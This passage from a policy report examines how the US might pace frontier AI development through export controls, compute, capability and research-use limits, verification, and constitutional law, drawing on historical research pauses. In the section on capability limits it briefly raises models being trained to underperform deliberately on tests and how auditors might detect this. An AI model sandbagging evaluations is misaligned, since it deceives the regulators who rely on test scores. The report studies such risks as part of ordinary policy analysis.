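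Lawmakers want to add two other measures to the defense bill. The Chip Security Act would require a way to verify where exported chips are, and the MATCH Act would press allies such as the Netherlands to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. On December 3, Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled his support for the chip measures, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that his was the last approval the measures needed to be added to the bill. Congress had not passed the bill as of December 5.

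The administration has also restricted rental of advanced American chips. Under a rule that took effect on November 19, data centers need a license to use these chips to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, even if the data center is in another country. The rule also extends license requirements for the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

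Export controls complement a domestic limit. If American companies had to train less, chipmakers would look for other customers, and the controls would keep many of the spare chips from Chinese developers. Sen. Elissa Slotkin's call for a pause in December also included an end to chip sales to China.

The controls could also backfire. Beijing has denounced the measures in the defense bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Chinese commentators argue that more restrictions will push the country's companies to become self-sufficient. This may already be happening. Bessent says China has ordered few H200s while it builds its own chips, though he thinks its chipmakers are probably many years behind. In the racing model, doubling the American lead from 0.1 to 0.2 would make the race no safer if the controls also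 doubled enmity from 0.5 to 1.

### What inspectors could check

Rep. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wants an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". The last step of Amodei's plan depends on something similar. Such an agreement would achieve little unless inspectors could detect cheating by either side.

The easiest thing to check is the number of chips in large data centers. Satellites can spot the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, and inspectors could count the chips inside and compare serial numbers with sales records. Training a model with 10^26 operations in three months would take about 32,000 H200 chips running at 40% of their top speed. With cooling, they would use about 45 megawatts, as much as 37,000 American homes. A government might hide that among ordinary data centers. A run 100 times larger, on the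 same type of chip and in the same time, would need 4.5 gigawatts, about the output of four large nuclear reactors, and would be very hard to hide.

A chip's location can also be checked in principle. A trusted computer sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometers of the computer. The method works only if the chip's code stays secret.

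Finding out what the chips are doing is much harder. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally record a snapshot of the weights they are training and that the developer keep a log of the run. Inspectors would then examine a sample of chips and repeat parts of the training to see whether the snapshots matched the log. The method would need new security features and a good deal of engineering, and both countries would worry about spies among the inspectors.

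Existing methods could therefore support a rough cap on very large training runs. They would be much less useful for enforcing a ban on AI-driven research, because a model writing code for its successor looks from outside like a model writing code for a customer. Reinforcement learning poses a similar problem because the model spends much of the run producing answers, as it does when serving the public.

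Arms control gives some reason to hope that limits on AI could be verified. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, American and Soviet (later Russian) inspectors each monitored a missile plant in the other's country for 13 years. But chips are smaller than missiles and have many peaceful uses, and inspectors of AI development would need access to private companies' most valuable secrets.

### A limit that waits for China

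Congress could also pass a limit that takes effect only when China adopts a comparable one. Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. A conditional limit would address their objection. His bill with Sanders would instead start the American pause while the government pursued agreements abroad.

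In the game above, such a law would remove the outcome in which the United States slows down alone. If China made the same commitment, the countries would either both slow down and get 10 or both race and get 9 at the lower risk. Both would then prefer to slow down, even if neither trusted the other's motives. Similarly, the Paris climate agreement took effect only after at least 55 countries producing at least 55% of global emissions had joined.

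The weakness of a conditional limit is that nothing happens until China acts. Someone would also have to decide whether China was complying, and a president who opposed the limit could always find the evidence inadequate. To reduce these problems, Congress could name an official to make the decision, require a published explanation and suspend the limit automatically if China broke its promise. It could also start with a short waiting period for American companies, which would use up only part of the lead, and make any longer wait conditional on China.

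### Why release rules are less exposed to this objection

A rule on release in the American market can bind foreign sellers too. If Congress required a safety test before a model went on sale, Alibaba would have to pass it to reach American customers, as Toyota has to meet American crash standards. The test might favor companies with better lawyers, but it wouldn't favor Chinese companies over American ones. American developers could also keep training and using stronger models while they waited for approval, so in a short delay they would lose sales but little of their technical lead. China already assesses many AI services before the public can use them.

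Open-weight models are an exception. Congress could stop American cloud companies from hosting an untested Chinese model, but it would struggle to stop people from downloading the weights from a foreign website. An American developer that published its weights would have to obey the rule, while a Chinese rival with no American business could ignore it.

If the testing rule also delayed exports of American models, a Chinese company could sign up customers in Brazil or Indonesia in the meantime. Congress could avoid this by applying the rule only to sales in the United States, but other countries might not want a model that Americans weren't yet allowed to buy.

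## Can a limit on pace be defined, enforced and upheld in court?

Congress could probably write a limit on pace that works for a year or two, but the limit would need continual revision. No single measurement tracks the speed of AI development well, and better training methods make any fixed limit looser over time. Courts would probably uphold a limit on the computing a developer uses if Congress authorized it clearly. Restrictions on publishing research would be much harder to defend in court.

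### What could a law limit?

| What the law limits | What an inspector measures | When the measurement is available | How progress could continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Number of chips, how long they run and how fully they work | Estimate before training; total afterward | More efficient methods; more computing when the model is in use |
| Measured capability | Test scores | Once there is a model to test, even a half-trained one | Deliberate underperformance; gains that the tests miss |
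| Spending | Accounts, contracts and payroll | Budgets in advance; audited figures months later | Cheaper chips; spending by partners |
| Chips and data centers | Buildings, power supply and chip counts | Up to two years before a large site opens | Moving existing chips to training; spreading a run over several sites |
| Use of AI in AI research | Activity logs, model versions and staff interviews | Continuously, if inspectors have access | Relabeling research as product work |

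A cap on spending is the easiest of these to audit, but it would weaken quickly. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, a developer with a frozen budget could buy about 2.2 times as much computing after two years. The definition of spending would also matter. The FRONTIER Act counts money spent on security and evaluation as "AI-related development expenditures". That works for sorting developers by size, but under a cap with the same definition, money a company spent on testing a model would leave less for training it.

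Data centers give the earliest warning, since a gigawatt site takes about two years to build. A limit on them might have to cover small sites too. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that developers may learn to train one model across many small clusters. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favors halting frontier development.

Congress could also limit the share of a company's computing that goes to research. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that developers use at least 70% of their computing to serve customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Developers would have to publish the safety work, so a company that disguised other research as safety would be giving its results to rivals. The proposal would also bar developers from buying AI-generated data or training on their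 customers' data, because a friendly "customer" could otherwise use the model to produce training data and sell it back.

### What a fixed compute limit would allow after two years

If Congress banned training runs above 10^26 operations in December 2026 and never changed the limit, developers would keep learning to get the same performance from less computing, through better algorithms and training data. In February, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimated that the computing needed for the same performance falls by a factor of about 10 each year, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50.

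If methods become 10 times more efficient each year, a run of 10^26 operations in December 2028 would match one that takes 10^28 operations with today's methods. The equivalent would be 4 × 10^26 at the low end of Epoch's range and 2.5 × 10^29 at the high end.

Other estimates also vary widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites one for language models up to 2023, in which the computing needed to reach a given level of capability halves every 8.4 months, or about a sevenfold gain in two years. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* implies a 3,600-fold gain over the same period. MIRI's figure measures how little computing developers need to reach a level that someone else has already reached, which is easier than getting there first.

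The limit would still slow companies down. Epoch finds that the computing used to train frontier models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. If that continued, developers without a limit would use 25 times as much computing after two years and use it 100 times as efficiently, for a combined gain of 2,500. Under the limit, they would have only the 100-fold gain from efficiency. Because capability rises roughly with the logarithm of computing, they would still make nearly 60% of the expected progress.

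Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, though Ho also wrote Epoch's February estimate. They combined scores from 38 benchmarks on one scale and found that the best models improved by 0.55 units a year. With training compute held constant, better methods alone would add about 0.3 units a year. Over two years, that would be slightly more than the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The 0.3 figure is again very uncertain, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5.

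The largest training runs already exceed 10^26 operations, so a limit at that level would set the leading developers back at first. But a company whose best model took 10^27 operations could build an equally good one within the limit after about a year.

These calculations may overstate what developers could do. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that some of the most important improvements save far more computing in large runs than in small ones. In runs of 10^16 operations, a decade of progress may have cut the computing needed by a factor of only 20, while earlier work estimated 22,000. If runs stopped growing, the savings from these improvements would stop growing too. The evidence is thin, however, because the largest experiments used about 10^18 operations, a hundred-millionth of the limit in this example.

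Officials could lower the limit as methods improve. At Epoch's central rate, they would have to cut it to 10^24 operations after two years to hold capability steady. About 320 H200 chips could do a run of that size in three months. The law would then cover many organizations far from the frontier, and hiding a run would be fairly easy. Barnett thinks restraining AI for more than a few months would probably also require restrictions on research into better methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes such restrictions alongside its compute limits.

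#### Computing that the limit might miss

A pacing law would need to count post-training (fine-tuning and reinforcement learning), as the FRONTIER Act does. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

Developers could still dispute the total computing used to train a model. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that a company could claim to have spread its computing across several models, or that much of the computing contributed nothing to the final model. It could also have a large model write training examples for a small one and leave that work out of the small model's total.

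The bigger gap is the computing a model uses after training. Many models do better if they work on a problem for longer, or try several answers and combine them. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from Google DeepMind and GovAI, gives the example of DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by processing 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens, the small pieces of text a model reads and writes.

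A training limit wouldn't cover the computing used to run a model after training, and a developer can't tell in advance how long its customers will run it. This gap may matter less for the most dangerous uses. If those need a huge amount of computing, they may be possible only in large data centers that inspectors already monitor.

### Limiting what models can do

A limit on capability would not loosen as methods improved. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. A law could halve that pace by limiting the rise to 7 points a year. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026, so under that limit the company's models would have to stay at or below 173 until September 2027.

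A single overall score hides differences between abilities. Astra scored 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, while Claude Fable 5.1, with a lower overall score, got 167 on software engineering. A developer could comply with an overall limit and still make its models much better at AI research by neglecting other subjects. Separate limits for the most worrying abilities would help, but a company could train its model to do badly on tests of those abilities. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could detect this by fine-tuning the model on the tested tasks and searching the company's research records.

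Test scores also arrive late, since nobody can test a model before it exists. Using simulated data, Ho and colleagues found that their method took two to three months to detect a doubling in the speed of progress under realistic conditions. When the speed had not changed, the method raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. That error rate is tolerable for deciding where to look more closely, but it would make the method a poor basis for a fine.

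The measured pace of AI development can also depend on who measures it. In August, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) noted that Anthropic's own benchmarking suggested a faster trend, while Epoch's independent index showed no recent speed-up. Officials would need access to unreleased models to know which to believe.

### Limiting the use of AI in research

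Limiting AI's role in research would directly restrict the process that Amodei and METR think is speeding up development. One proposal from the AI Futures Project, stricter than Amodei's waiting period, would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier.

A model's age is hard to determine because developers update their models constantly. If every update reset a model's age to zero, a company that fixed a security fault in an old model couldn't use it for nine months. If small updates didn't count, a company could turn an old model into a new one through a long series of them.

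Inspectors would also have to decide which work counts as AI research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes tracking automation through experiments, staff surveys and operating records. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish some such figures, including how much work AI leads and how often people intervene. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that neither company has proposed a level at which those figures would trigger a limit. It also cites a survey in which an AI researcher said such a level is hard to choose because "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger behind it.

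Bodkin and colleagues propose a test in which an auditor would pick a piece of work, such as a change to a training method, and ask the researchers responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, work on it would stop until they could. This would tie the pace of research to human understanding, which makes sense if the main worry is loss of control. But a company with plenty of good staff could still move very fast, and it would have a strong reason to contest a failed test.

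Fist and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, would have officials first specify which kinds of automated research pose severe risks, and at what level. The policy would then push only companies that exceeded that level to move chips and staff toward serving customers or improving safety. They accept that research "paced" in this way might still improve AI much faster than today, which some supporters of a slowdown would probably not call pacing.

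### Why a release is easier to regulate

A release has a date and a finished product that officials can test. Under an approval system, the developer also has a reason to supply evidence, because it wants the regulator's approval. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests limiting how often companies move to a new generation of frontier models, partly because anyone can see the release dates. Such a limit would be easy to enforce, but a company could build two generations of models between releases.

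Training is harder to define. A developer might run hundreds of small experiments, start a large run, stop it to fix a problem, resume, and then fine-tune several versions of the result. A law would have to specify which of these steps needs permission, or when the developer has begun a new model.

Barnett replies that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, most of which are in relatively few large data centers, but a few chips can run the finished model. The weights of the best open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. If a model would be too dangerous for anyone to use, preventing the training run is much easier than finding every copy later.

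This is a strong argument for controlling the very largest runs, but a weaker one for controlling runs of 10^26 operations. Epoch estimates that the largest known data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. If the chips ran at 40% of their top speed, a run of 10^26 operations would use about 2% of that capacity for three months, or all of it for two days. Inspectors could easily find the building, but they would need the company's records to find the run.

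Those records would be easier to get in the United States than abroad. If Congress granted the powers, an American regulator could demand the logs, question employees under oath and prosecute anyone who falsified the evidence.

### Is training a model protected speech?

No court appears to have decided whether model training or model weights count as speech under the First Amendment, or whether Congress may cap training. The answers may depend on exactly what a law restricts.

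In *AI + 1A*, a paper from the policy group TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) argues that the First Amendment protects a developer's choice of training data, goals and guardrails. He relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated social media companies' decisions about what to show users as editorial judgment.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not weights, because people read algorithms to learn ideas, while weights mainly tell a computer what to do. In the best-known case, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, a mathematician challenged a rule requiring a license to export his encryption program. A federal judge and then an appeals panel treated the source code as speech, but the appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and it never issued a final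 decision.

A compute limit might survive in court even if training is speech, because it would apply equally to a model trained on poetry and one trained on software. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), a case about burning draft cards, the Supreme Court allowed laws that restrict expression only as a side effect, provided they serve an important public interest and restrict no more speech than they need to. A capability limit would be more vulnerable to challenge, especially if it depended on the content of a model's output, such as what it can tell people about viruses.

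A ban on publishing weights is harder to judge. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted what the program did. The government could argue that a ban on publishing weights likewise targets what the weights do.

Congress would have much more trouble stopping a scientist from publishing a paper on efficient training. Mark and Scher call this a classic prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. To justify one, the government must show that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. A paper describing how to make training 20% cheaper would rarely meet that test, although many such papers together would undermine a compute limit. Congress might do better to restrict the large experiments behind them.

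Recent lawsuits have left the main questions open. In 2025, the first court to consider whether a chatbot's output is speech was "not prepared" to hold that it is, according to *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (Lyons, 2026). That case settled. In a second case, xAI is challenging a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. The Institute for Law and AI reports that the judge refused to suspend the law but saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, and the company appealed. A ruling for xAI could also affect limits on pace, because any such limit would require developers to report what they are doing. Confidential reports to a regulator would probably be easier to defend than public ones.

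### How much can Congress leave to an agency?

Congress can let an agency set a limit if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The Supreme Court hasn't struck down a law for breaking this rule since 1935. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court let the Federal Communications Commission keep setting the charges that pay for subsidized phone and internet service. The draft SAFE AI Act's power to limit growth in capabilities would be easier to defend in court if Congress listed the dangers and costs that officials must weigh.

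An agency that acted without clear authority would probably lose in court. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of vast economic and political importance. If the Commerce Department used its FRONTIER Act power over safety frameworks to cap every training run, a developer could argue that Congress had authorized only rules about documents. Since 2024, judges have also stopped deferring to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so they would decide for themselves what a phrase like "greatly accelerate" means.

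Even with clear authority, officials might act too slowly. An agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and respond to them before issuing a final rule. If training became 10 times as efficient each year, a compute limit that took 18 months to revise would be about 30 times too loose by the time it was replaced.

Settling definitions can take even longer. Khan points out that four years after a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, the government still hadn't settled which incidents companies must report. Congress could avoid some of this delay by writing into the statute a schedule that lowers the limit every few months unless officials suspend it.

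### Would the government have to pay?

The Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use. A developer under a training limit would still own its chips and weights, so it would have to show that the rule went far enough to amount to a taking. No court seems to have considered such a claim about an AI model.

Older cases mostly favor the government. In 1942, it ordered nonessential gold mines to close to free miners and equipment for more urgent war work. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Supreme Court held that the government didn't owe the mine owners compensation. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Court found that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking that required compensation. Courts usually weigh the financial loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the kind of government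 action involved. A developer that could still use its chips to serve customers would have a fairly weak claim to compensation.

A takings claim would be stronger if the government seized a model's weights for its own use or made a company reveal trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Court held that trade secrets can be property, and that the government can take that property by disclosing the secrets after promising confidentiality. The AI Futures Project's plan for published safety research might raise this problem if it exposed secret training methods. If the government lost such a case, it would usually have to pay the company, but the rule would stay in force.

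### Have governments paced research before?

Biologists have twice paused some of their most worrying experiments, and drug companies need permission to test new drugs on people. These examples are evidence against the argument, sometimes made by skeptics, that nobody can control the speed of research.

#### Recombinant DNA, 1974–75

In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They worried that the experiments could create bacteria that resisted antibiotics or carried genes from cancer-causing viruses. The pause had no legal force and relied on scientists' respect for their colleagues, but scientists seem to have complied. It lasted until February 1975, when about 150 people met at Asilomar, California, and agreed to resume most of the work under safety precautions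 matched to the risk.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned that approach into guidelines in 1976 and made them a condition of its grants. Competition soon tested them. In 1977, a team racing to clone the insulin gene at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of DNA that NIH had not yet certified. The team later destroyed the clones.

The 1974 pause on a few kinds of recombinant DNA experiments lasted about seven months, in a small academic field with little money at stake. Frontier AI companies have investors, customers and billions of dollars' worth of chips. OpenAI's short pauses had a similar purpose, but the company imposed them on itself and could end them when it liked.

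#### Gain-of-function research, 2014–17

In October 2014, the US government paused new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. NIH's director later said that the pause had halted 21 projects and that the agency then exempted 10 of them. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and began reviewing the riskiest proposals case by case before funding them.

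One exception resembles a capability limit. In 2016, NIH let the research group EcoHealth Alliance continue making hybrid coronaviruses, provided that it stop and report if any grew more than 10 times as well as the original virus. NIH said in 2021 that the group had failed to report a relevant result promptly. EcoHealth disputed this, so even a numerical limit in a single grant led to an argument about whether and when the researchers had crossed it.

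The pause didn't bind researchers with private or foreign money. The comparison with AI is weakest on enforcement because frontier developers don't depend on federal research grants. Congress would need fines, licenses or control over chips to enforce a limit on pace.

#### Permission for human drug trials

Drug regulation is the strongest example of legally enforced pacing. Before testing a new drug on people in the United States, a company must send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its laboratory results and a plan for the trial. The company can start the trial after 30 days unless the FDA objects. The agency can also halt a trial under way, inspect the sites and reject unsound data. A separate ethics committee must approve each trial.

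The 30-day rule keeps an agency from blocking research by doing nothing. Congress could copy it for a developer's first use of a new model in AI research. The developer would wait a fixed period, and the agency could object. But companies need the FDA's permission only to test drugs on people, and they can look for promising molecules as fast as they like. Drug trials therefore offer little guidance on how to limit training itself.

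Drug companies and AI developers also have different incentives. A drug company can't profit much from an untested drug that it keeps to itself, and it needs good trial data to win approval to sell it. An AI developer can use an unreleased model to build the next one, so it has more reason to start early and less need for the regulator's approval.
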